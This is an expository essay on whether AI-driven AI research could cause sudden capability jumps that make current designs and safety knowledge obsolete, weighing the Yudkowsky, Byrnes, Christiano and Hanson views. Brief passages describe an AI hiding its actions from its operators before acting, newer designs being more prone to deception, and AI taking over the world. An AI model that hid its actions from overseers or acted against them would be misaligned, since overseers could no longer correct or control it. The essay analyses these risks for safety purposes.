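# Can AI-driven research produce sudden jumps that make earlier AI designs obsolete?

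## What counts as a jump, a speed-up and an obsolete design

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of improving AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these systems write most of the code at the companies that build them, and that research staff hand core tasks to teams of AI agents, programs that carry out a job over many steps. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) start from that argument in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* and trace how AI could speed up its own improvement through software, chip design and chip factories. Software has the shortest delays of the three, because a company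 can use a better model for research almost as soon as it exists.

People disagree about where AI-driven research will lead partly because they use "jump", "speed-up" and "obsolete" to mean different things. A claim that is true under one meaning can be false under another.

### How a frontier model is made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. Developers set those numbers in stages. In pretraining, the network predicts what comes next at each point in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the numbers to make the correct continuation slightly more likely. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from this simple process and that the other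 techniques mostly harness it.

Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the network predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the piece of text that came next. The loss is 0.69 if the network always gives the correct next piece a probability of one half, and 1.39 if it always gives it one quarter.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model makes many attempts at tasks with checkable answers, such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, depend heavily on this stage. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. Developers then add software that lets the model run code, use tools or work alongside copies of itself. A model's design consists of its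 architecture (how the network is laid out), its data, its training method and the software around it.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that the final training run takes about three months, and later stages much less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing power, or compute, in 2024. The other 90% was experiment compute. Researchers try an idea on a small model, test it again on a larger one if the idea helps, and put it into the final run only if the gain persists.

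Better models come from more compute, better methods and better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* groups methods and data as software progress, and argues that data may account for most of it. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered text and to examples that other models generated for training.

### Compute multipliers and effective compute

More compute improves a model fairly predictably, so researchers measure a better method by how much compute it saves. An improvement that gives the same result with a third of the compute is a compute multiplier of 3. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used the term repeatedly in interviews in 2023, according to the blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023). One example is DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one, BERT. Epoch AI notes that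 it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the compute, a multiplier of more than 30.

Effective compute is a training run's compute times all the multipliers the developer has accumulated. Suppose a company trained last year's model with 100 units of compute. This year it has 400 units, a data-filtering method with a multiplier of 2 and an architecture change with a multiplier of 3. If the two improvements do not interfere with each other, they combine to a factor of 6, and effective compute is 400 × 6 = 2,400 units. The new model should then perform as well as last year's design would have with 24 times the compute, with a factor of 4 coming from hardware and a factor of 6 from research.

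Nobody outside the companies knows the real factors well. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training together is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

A multiplier can also vary with the size of the training run. Epoch AI describes a comparison between the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, and the older LSTM network. The Transformer's advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A new design can therefore bring a modest improvement in a small experiment and a much larger one in a large run, or the reverse.

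### Why faster researchers do not mean equally fast progress

The labour speed-up is the factor by which AI multiplies the working speed of AI researchers. Under the test in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the labour speed-up is 4 if a company would be equally happy with its present AI help or with no AI and staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. AI could do 90% of a company's work, by some ways of counting, and still be much less useful than a tenfold labour speed-up.

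The overall speed-up is the factor by which AI capabilities improve faster than before. It must be smaller than the labour speed-up as long as compute does not speed up as well. If a project takes a researcher two days of work and then three days of waiting for an experiment to run, a labour speed-up of 4 cuts the work to half a day and the project to three and a half days, so it finishes only 1.4 times as fast. Infinitely fast work would raise that to 1.7. Researchers can reduce the waiting somewhat by choosing experiments more carefully or making them smaller. But some progress also comes from larger training runs, which depend on how many chips a company can obtain.

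The difference between staff productivity and the overall pace of progress matters when companies publish figures. In April 2026 Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Claude Mythos Preview, a model then in internal use. On average, they estimated that it made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated an overall speed-up of less than two times. Redwood Research doubts that the labour speed-up was really fourfold, but calculates that if it were, progress would be about 1.75 times as fast.

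### Three patterns of progress

If a hypothetical index of AI capability has risen by 10 points a year and now stands at 120, progress could depart from that trend in three ways.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Jump | 120 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
| Trend break | 120 | 140 | 160 | 180 |
| Compounding growth | 120 | 135 | 158 | 191 |

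In a jump, or discontinuity, a single release scores 10 points above the trend, and the index then climbs at its old rate. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain, so this jump counts as one year. In a trend break, no single release stands out, but from some date the index gains 20 points a year. Under compounding growth, the yearly gain keeps rising, and in the table it is 50% larger each year than the year before. Davidson and colleagues use "accelerating progress" in this last sense, where each step of a given size takes less time than the one before.

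Real scores have a margin of error. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one number, is the closest real counterpart to the invented index. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from June 2026, a score of 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. With a similar margin of about 3 points either way, an observer could not distinguish the three patterns in the table using only the one-year scores. After two years, the observer could distinguish the jump from the other two patterns. The trend break and the compounding curve would still be only 2 points apart, and distinguishing them would take a third year.

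The same difficulty arises with actual data. OpenAI has published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight segments to the figures and found a break in February 2026, after which loss fell about seven times as fast. But a fit limited to two straight segments will find a bend even where the true path is a curve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three of them, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as before. Several steadily accelerating curves fitted nearly as well.

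The measured speed-up also depends on the date chosen as the turning point. Anthropic divided the recent slope of its own version of the ECI by the earlier slope and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on which model it used to mark that point.

More data can settle such cases. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* recalls that METR's original report speculatively suggested a faster trend from 2024, based on six data points, and that later models confirmed it. But Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves the parts of model-building that suit it until the remaining parts limit further progress. Such a spurt would look like compounding growth until it stopped. If the low-level code that runs on the chips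 is 50% efficient, for instance, AI can at most double its speed.

The scale of the index can also create or remove an apparent pattern. If a quantity doubles every year, its graph gets steeper over time on an ordinary axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths before testing whether progress has sped up, so a steady doubling time counts as no acceleration on that measure.

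### Three senses of "obsolete"

In the mildest sense, a model becomes obsolete when another outperforms it, even though it still works as well as before. In Epoch AI's records, 13 reasoning models in turn set a new high on the ECI between September 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven or eight weeks.

A training recipe becomes obsolete when no developer would choose to build a frontier model that way again. The Transformer made the LSTM obsolete in this sense. Such changes are much rarer than new leading models, and most advances change only part of the recipe. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, has newer components but does not look very different from GPT-2 as an algorithm. Reasoning models likewise kept pretraining and added much more reinforcement learning.

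Design knowledge is what people know about building, predicting, testing and correcting models of a given design, such as how loss falls as compute grows, which tests reveal a dangerous ability, and what kind of training removes a bad habit. It becomes obsolete when it no longer describes the systems that companies build. For example, if a new design reasoned in a form that people could not read, every safety method that relies on reading a model's reasoning would fail, even if it had worked well before. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, says that a solution that works for one system may carry over to others of similar construction, but developers cannot count on that when designs differ widely.

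Each kind of obsolescence can occur without the others. A company that runs an old recipe with ten times the compute will outperform its previous model, but most design knowledge will still apply. A new architecture can replace a recipe while the existing safety tests still work. A hundred small changes could together produce a system on which the old tests measure nothing useful, even if none of them appeared as a jump on any index.

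Most of the dispute is about whether knowledge of current AI designs will still apply to later ones. Few people doubt that later models will outperform those of 2026, and a change of training recipe matters mainly to the people who train models. But if knowledge of current designs stops applying, what researchers have spent years learning about how to test and correct today's models may be of little use with far more capable systems, which need that work most.

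This danger doesn't depend on a jump either. *Takeoff* separates the speed of progress from its continuity, and treats continuity as how unsurprising each advance is. Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which, after AI research is fully automated, the pace rises tenfold within about 18 months, so that a year's progress at the present rate takes about five weeks. On the invented index, progress would eventually reach 100 points a year. The line could be smooth and easy to extrapolate, but a safety test that took a year to develop would still be 100 points behind by the time it was ready.

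### The question and the three views

Three views differ on how far AI can speed up the research that produces better AI, whether the gains will come as jumps or as steeper trends, and whether they can become large while people's knowledge of today's designs still applies. On the discontinuity view, automated research will suddenly find new kinds of design to which that knowledge no longer applies. On the continuity view, progress may be very fast but will not create such a gap. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's version of this view, in which the world will have very powerful AI before it has incredibly powerful AI, and so will see the weaker kind at work first. On the bottleneck view, shortages of compute and data, and the time that experiments take, will keep the overall speed-up modest even when AI does most of the research labour.

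## The view that AI research will bring sudden jumps and new designs

This view starts from the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Good (1965) described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good argued that once a machine can design better machines than people can, its successors can design even better ones, leaving people far behind.

Good's argument does not settle how much each improvement helps with the next. If every improvement makes the following one much harder to find, the process will fade out after a few rounds. Two later writers make the fullest case for sudden jumps. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, bases his case on what happens when a mind can improve its own design. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that a much better kind of design has yet to be found,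 and that finding it would cause a jump even if AI did little of the research.

### Returns on reinvested thinking

Yudkowsky treats self-improvement as an investment. An AI uses thinking time to find better algorithms or get more computing power, which improves its ability to think, and it can then reinvest that improvement in the same way. He calls the return on each round k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If a first improvement has size 1, it leads to a second of size k, a third of size k², and so on. The improvements add up to 2 if k is 0.5 and to 10 if k is 0.9, and progress then stops. If k is above 1, the sum has no limit, and progress continues until something outside the process stops it.

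The length of each round matters too. In the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started up in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006. The reaction doubled only every two minutes because it depended on the small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the neutrons that emerge at once had reached the same k on their own, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI to prefer changes with short rounds, such as rewriting its own software, to waiting for new chip factories. An investment that grows 0.1% an hour compounds to about 6,300 times its original value in a year, far more than one that grows 100-fold in a year.

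This is also why Yudkowsky thinks past economic growth is a poor guide. Farming, science and computers all raised human output, but people couldn't use the gains to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level methods of thinking, whereas an AI could make such improvements to itself. He expects the largest returns from better-designed minds and the smallest from adding more minds of the same kind, since no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work. In a 2008 online debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson preferred to rely on measured growth curves rather than untested mechanisms.

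Diminishing returns are the most direct objection to the argument. In many search problems, each equal gain in performance requires several times more computing power than the last. If work *w* produced an improvement of only ln(*w*), a million units of work would produce about 14 units of improvement, and putting those 14 back into the work would add roughly 0.00001. Yudkowsky responds by citing the history of the human brain.

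### Human evolution as evidence

Natural selection improved our ancestors' brains by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky sees no sign that this became sharply harder as intelligence rose. If it had, each step should have taken much longer than the one before, but the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years and the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans about 1.8 million. Brain size grew about fourfold over the whole period, so the gains did not require a hundredfold increase in hardware. The brain also uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had stopped being worth that energy, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, but they grew.

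Three fossils prove little by themselves, because nobody can measure how much more intelligent each species was than the last. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger over time, which would hide any increase in the difficulty of improving it. Yudkowsky concedes that the first point is hard to settle with numbers, but says that tools, campfires and brain sizes suggest steady or slightly quickening progress. He answers the second with a limit from genetics. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a population of size *N*, and needs about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations to do so. For a 3% advantage in a population of half a million, that means a 6% chance and 875 generations. Mutations with much smaller benefits would mostly have died out, so the benefit of each improvement cannot have shrunk very far.

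A harder problem for this view is that much of the human lead over chimpanzees may come from a single change, the ability to pass on knowledge through language and build on it. An AI that has learned from human writing can't gain that ability a second time. Yudkowsky accepts that such thresholds exist but doubts that all of them lie in the past. AI systems could, for example, copy a complete skill from one system to another, which people can't do between brains.

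*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* disputes how much room for improvement remains. It argues that an intelligence explosion within hours or days is unlikely because brains are already reasonably efficient and intelligence needs compute in predictable amounts. One reply in the comments is that the same reasoning would seem to rule out the human lead over other animals. A middle position in the comments is that software improves 10- to 1,000-fold over 6 to 12 months before slow hardware changes hold it back.

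The fossil record is reasonable evidence that intelligence does not suddenly become harder to improve near the human level. It is much weaker evidence about how fast AI could improve, because AI research depends on experiments and chips, and the history of the brain does not show how quickly a company could run those experiments or obtain those chips.

### A better design that nobody has found

Byrnes starts from the premise that language models will never become superintelligent, meaning far better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He thinks more data, more reinforcement learning and better surrounding software would not change this. He argues that nearly all their power comes from imitating human text, which takes them quickly to the level of existing knowledge but offers no clear way beyond it. Children who grow up without a grammatical language can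 create one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did with a new sign language. Byrnes doubts that a language model could do the same if its training text contained no grammar. He also notes that people can found a company and build it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without help from any outside intelligence, while AI systems still need human help.

One objection is that language models already do more AI research than this premise suggests. Byrnes expects them to remain research aids, like search engines and programming libraries, but Chan and colleagues report that research staff at AI companies now hand core tasks to teams of AI agents. The premise could still hold, because people still assign those tasks, and Byrnes's claim is about AI completing whole projects without human help. Byrnes also argues that if language models do discover the next design, people will still face the same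 dangers once it exists.

The next premise is that a simpler and more powerful learning method exists. Byrnes offers the human cortex as proof. The cortex has about 100 million similar units, and the instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome. With that one design, unmodified, humans developed farming, science and space rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. He guesses that an AI using a comparable method could reach human level with a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would be about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> arithmetic operations, which tens of thousands of groups around the world could carry out.

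If such a method existed, companies spending billions on AI should perhaps have found it already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear long after they first became possible, but gives a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. A stronger objection in the comments is that natural selection can only build on changes that are immediately useful, so the brain's method probably consists of many separately useful parts, and researchers should expect partial versions to work partly. Another commenter replied that inventors improved the steam engine step by step, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

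### How much research would remain

Whether the jump is sudden depends most on what happens after the new method first does something impressive. Byrnes estimates that turning it into superintelligence would then take 0 to 30 person-years of research. The scenario forecast *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead all the way to superintelligence, estimates millions of person-years for the same progress. Byrnes expects this stage to last two years at most, and he does not rule out that a single training run could complete it.

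His reason is that a method without imitation has to build up to human understanding from nothing. Until it gets there, it can do little that language models don't already do better, so it attracts little attention. Once it gets there, he sees nothing that would keep it at that level. He compares it with AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled player, and very little more to get it far beyond the best humans.

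Byrnes's main critic in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* disputes this with figures from the same family of programs. The critic estimates that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play, or from about 2 to about 7.5 standard deviations above the median human player, took 30 to 300 times more compute. That is a gain of 2 to 4 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. For AI in general, the critic expects a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of the best humans. If that rate held throughout, the same rise would take nearly 40,000 times more compute.

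The critic also points out that a simple core idea does not guarantee quick development. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet it took years of research to bring them to their present level. Developers could also combine an early version of the new method with imitation of human data, which would make it useful sooner and spread the gains over a longer period. Byrnes replied that imitation would hinder a brain-like learner. A person who hears a puzzling remark asks what it means, and a reflex to repeat the remark would not help them understand it.

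The estimate of 0 to 30 person-years is the weakest part of the case. Byrnes gives reasons why the early stages should be hard, but a method that is hard to get working can also be hard to improve. One commenter asked for an argument that would rule this out. The comparison with AlphaZero does not provide one, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate unlimited reliable feedback for itself.

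Byrnes concludes from these premises that knowledge of today's models will transfer poorly to the new design. The current relation between compute and performance would no longer apply. The new system would keep learning after its tests, so it could gain a dangerous ability that it lacked when tested. He also expects it to be more prone to deception than language models. Developers might never release a weaker version, in which case nobody would have practical experience with the design before it became superintelligent.

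This conclusion depends heavily on there being little research left to do. If a new design took five years to get from its first impressive results to superintelligence, researchers could use that time to learn how it behaves. The critic expects the transition to take roughly six months to a few years, possibly a decade. The critic also thinks the new method could be combined with language models at first, so some existing knowledge would carry over. Byrnes doubts that this combination would help, because he thinks the cortex's learning method matters most and developers already use the brain's other useful techniques.

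### Where a jump could come from

The two arguments contain three sources of a jump. One is a threshold at which AI can do a whole research job. While people still do a tenth of the work at their old speed, the job can go at most ten times as fast, however fast the AI is. Once AI does all the work, human labour no longer limits its speed. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether AI progress could then keep accelerating through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Good's argument starts from an AI that surpasses people at everything, but Yudkowsky thinks an AI could cross such a threshold well before that.

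But the human share may shrink in stages. If it falls from 10% to 5% and then to 1%, the limit on the speedup rises from 10-fold to 20-fold and then to 100-fold. Progress would then be very fast, but it would not come in a single leap. Experiments would also still take time. Yudkowsky answers that the range between stalling and taking off need not be wide, and that an AI inside it would already be moving towards takeoff.

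A jump could also come from a single large insight, such as the learning method Byrnes expects. The usual objection is that past progress came from many small improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), using an earlier estimate that pretraining efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time and measured how much efficiency fell. Together, the innovations explained less than a tenfold gain at that scale, leaving a factor of at least 2,200 unexplained. *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the same work, attributes most of the total gain to innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

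These results give the jump view some support, because they suggest that a few changes of method mattered far more than the rest. They also show how a large insight can produce a smooth trend. If its advantage grows with compute, developers benefit gradually as they buy more chips. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes responds to the objection that progress comes from many small improvements. He considers this account somewhat misleading and argues that, where it is true, it reflects language models' dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, which a brain-like method would not share.

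The remaining source of sudden jumps is unused compute. A method whose advantage grows with scale would bring gradual gains if researchers found it while chips were scarce, but a company with enormous data centres could use it at full scale almost immediately. Yudkowsky describes a group that gets excited by early results and runs the same design on a hundred thousand times more computing power. In Byrnes's version, existing chips could run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs as soon as someone knew how to build one.

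The critic replies that companies would use up this stock along the way. The first version of a new method might need 1,000 times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime, and only a company with a very large cluster could train with it. The critic therefore expects AI to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that methods of this kind can support an argument for or against a software-driven explosion, because they make existing compute more valuable but may also make further progress depend on getting more of it.

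### What would count against the view

A language model that built a billion-dollar company without human help would be strong evidence against Byrnes's claim that such models cannot reach superintelligence. The claim that little research would remain would be wrong if a new design did impressive things that no language model could do, but was still well short of superintelligence after hundreds of person-years of work. If the first successful version needed one of the world's largest clusters and became cheaper only over several years, there would be no large stock of unused compute for a small group to exploit.

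Yudkowsky predicts that an AI improving itself without outside help will either stall or enter a fast intelligence explosion. An AI that improved itself at a steady, moderate pace for years would be evidence against this prediction. The systems of 2026 cannot yet test it, because people still direct the research. Anthropic's estimate of a less than twofold overall speed-up is for people and AI working together.

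Smooth progress in language models is little evidence for or against Byrnes's argument. He expects the decisive design to remain an obscure research topic until two years or less before superintelligence, which in 2025 he guessed was 5 to 25 years away. Until then, the world would look much the same whether or not such a design exists.

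## The view that progress will be fast but continuous

On the continuity view, weaker AI would change the world before superintelligence arrived, so the world could not still look much as it does today just two years beforehand. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made this case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated it at length. Christiano agrees that AI could transform the world within a few years, but he expects much more to happen beforehand than Yudkowsky does.

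### A slightly weaker AI comes first

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. The slightly worse AI would be almost as useful, so it would already bring very fast economic growth and large military advantages.

Competition for profit supports the argument. Christiano argues that if a company can justify spending a certain sum on an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth spending half as much on one that could only transform the world, because its owner would have earned six months of enormous profits. If many groups look for such opportunities, none of them should find a huge gain that everyone else has missed.

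This reasoning applies only where many people are already working on the problem. Christiano accepts that neglected fields are easier to improve, and he thinks progress in computer Go came partly from a shift from single programmers to a large team at the AI company DeepMind. He expects companies to spend trillions of dollars a year on AI and AI hardware before takeoff. In 2021 he estimated that spending on AI research was around $10 billion a year. The reasoning does not apply to Byrnes's scenario, in which the decisive design remains an obscure research topic until it suddenly works.

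Yudkowsky objects that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the effect. For example, no currency with most of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions appeared a year earlier. Small differences in ability can also change what an AI has reason to do. He argues that an AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would wait, while one that could hide all of them might act.

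Yudkowsky's main example is the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Christiano replies that chimpanzees were not selected for usefulness. Traits that are not selected for can change abruptly, but AI developers aim directly at usefulness, so he expects it to rise steadily. Yudkowsky answers that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a small change of design still brought very broad abilities. The human case shows that such changes are possible, but it is weaker evidence that well-funded developers, who measure usefulness at every step, would miss all the versions in between.

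### A test based on world output

Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a full four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%.

A takeoff that passes this test can still be very fast. If the one-year doubling came straight after the four-year one, world output would quadruple in five years, compared with a 16% rise at 3% annual growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to Mount Everest, which rises continuously but is too steep to ski down. Christiano isn't certain of even this much continuity, and gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

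One drawback of the test is that output depends on how quickly people adopt AI as well as on what it can do. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5% a year until AI abruptly ends the world, because regulation and bureaucracy will hold back AI's economic effects. For instance, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval and production cause most of the delay. In such a world, Christiano's test would show a fast takeoff even if AI's research ability had risen smoothly. The pace of AI research is a better guide to whether that research will produce jumps.

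### Self-improvement as ordinary research

Christiano predicts that AI will at some point double the overall productivity of people and AI working together on AI research. That figure already includes the effect of any remaining delays. The next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, any number of further doublings would fit within a year. Progress can therefore become extremely fast without a sudden jump.

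Christiano sees no special threshold where self-improvement begins. He argues that when AI's contribution to research overtakes the human contribution, the two will be about equal, so AI should then be improving at roughly the pace that human researchers had achieved. He estimates that AI would take about a year from that point, rather than weeks, to become twice as useful. He compares this to human culture, which overtook biological evolution as a source of change when it became as fast as evolution. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could identify when AI overtakes human researchers, or measure progress in AI well enough to compare its pace with theirs. Christiano suggests tracking how much less compute a fixed task needs each year.

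In his other reply, Yudkowsky returns to the nuclear reactor. A chain reaction behaves very differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001, so he argues that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or even an hour, before one that is great at it. But if every round of improvement required a three-month training run, a factor of 1.001 would take about 170 years to double the size of each improvement. Crossing a factor of 1 would cause a sudden change only if the factor kept rising quickly or the rounds were very short.

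Experience since 2021 fits Christiano's account fairly well. He predicted that year that slightly better coding assistants would replace poor ones, and that these tools would speed up coding considerably before takeoff. AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, while people still direct the research. This is only modest evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since he expected "various jumps" in coding ability but made no precise forecast.

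Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research* describes the same process. Researchers hand over whatever work current models can do, which helps them build better models that can take on more. The acceleration begins long before any AI can replace a researcher.

### How much comes from large insights

Continuity is more likely if progress consists of many small improvements. In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson argued that most of the value of innovation comes from small steps, and that the rare broad innovations usually need many smaller ones to support them. He expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but thinks it will spread across the world rather than begin with one team far ahead of everyone else.

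Hanson expects an AI's abilities to come mainly from accumulated knowledge and computing power, and much less from its basic architecture. He compares a mind to New York, which has badly placed roads and subways, but which few people would leave for a better-planned city with nothing in it. Even 20 insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it only about a millionfold, which he thinks would not let a single AI take over the world.

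Yudkowsky thinks intelligence is more like a car, a single machine whose parts work together. He also argues that some methods, such as the scientific method, make all other knowledge faster to gather. Hanson replies that science needed a large enough community of people but no change in the brain. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he similarly says of human origins that research points to several modest brain improvements behind language and culture.

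DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero renewed the dispute by playing Go better than earlier programs without using human knowledge of the game. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for large, sudden gains. Hanson, in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, replied that one large advance should no more change estimates of how advances are distributed than one large earthquake changes estimates for earthquakes, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He also suggested that if AI depended unusually heavily on large insights, its citations should be unusually concentrated, since most fields have a similar distribution of citations once each paper's count is divided by the field's average. But he later noted that citations might reflect only a paper's rank within its field, in which case the test would provide little evidence.

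In their experiments, Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gain in pretraining efficiency to a few changes of method, which is more direct evidence against Hanson's view. But the gains from those changes came gradually, as compute grew.

### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts searched for jumps in the history of other technologies. It offered between $50 and $500 for strong examples, according to Discover magazine. Researchers collected data on the promising cases and extended each earlier trend forward, usually as a straight line or an exponential curve. They then calculated how many years each advance would have taken at the old rate of progress.

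Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show how this works. The first one, found in 1911, worked below 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). By 1986 the record was around 30 kelvin, and a year later another material worked above 90. Between 1911 and 1986 the record rose by an average of about a third of a degree a year, so the extra 60 degrees equaled roughly 170 years of progress at that rate.

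AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it is clearly outside the past trend. The project examined 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more, but only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes all ten and suggests possible causes.

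| Event | Size of the jump | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure rose from 13 to 62.5 metres | Start of a century of rapid growth in height |
| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | About five times the weight of any earlier ship | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Short messages took hours instead of over a week | A new technology reached across the ocean |
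| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Far larger than the jump of 1858 | One businessman's persistence after the first cable failed |
| Paris Gun, First World War | Highest shot rose from about 1 mile to 25 | Germany wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times the speed of the fastest liners | Aircraft finally had enough range |
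| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Much longer span than any earlier bridge | New design theory and a very valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | From about 2 to 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight | New physics, huge investment and a critical mass |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Moscow to New York in 24 minutes instead of 14 hours | Rockets finally had enough range |
| Warm superconductor, 1987 | From around 30 to over 90 kelvin | A new class of material |

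Four of the ten concern the record for speed across the Atlantic. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but that progress didn't affect the record until one could fly the whole distance. Grace points out that people could have predicted the missile jump by watching the speed of rockets rise towards what an intercontinental flight requires. AI research could follow the same pattern. An AI's speed at separate tasks might improve steadily for years, then suddenly matter much more once it could complete a whole research project.

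The size of a jump also depends on how researchers extend the old trend. The steamship Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of an accelerating trend that fits the earlier ships better. An AI model that looks like a jump against a steady trend could also be close to what an accelerating trend predicts.

AI Impacts studied technologies that people already suspected of having jumped, so its cases overstate how common jumps are. *A prior for technological discontinuities* started with 50 technologies and found 12 that seemed to have made big jumps. If a third of those proved large and robust, the rate would be 4 in 50, or 8%, though a commenter on the essay thought that might be too high. The 8% covers a technology's whole history, so the chance of a jump in any one decade is much lower.

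This base rate makes a very large jump in AI's general ability unlikely unless there is a specific reason to expect one. Jumps on narrower measures are much less surprising. History is a limited guide because AI could do the research that produces its successors, which bridges and superconductors could not. If Byrnes is right that a far better learning method has yet to be discovered, nuclear weapons may be a closer comparison than most of the 50 technologies.

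### A sudden handover in software

Research could also speed up abruptly without any technical jump. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) looks at the handover from human to AI researchers. The handover begins when 1% more AI labour would speed up progress a tenth as much as 1% more human labour, and ends when it would speed up progress nine tenths as much. According to the paper, this could take anywhere from months to decades.

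AI should take over software work the fastest, because the tasks are entirely virtual and less varied than those in chipmaking, and much of the data needed to train AI on them is already online. Software also has the shortest delays, whereas a chip factory takes years to build.

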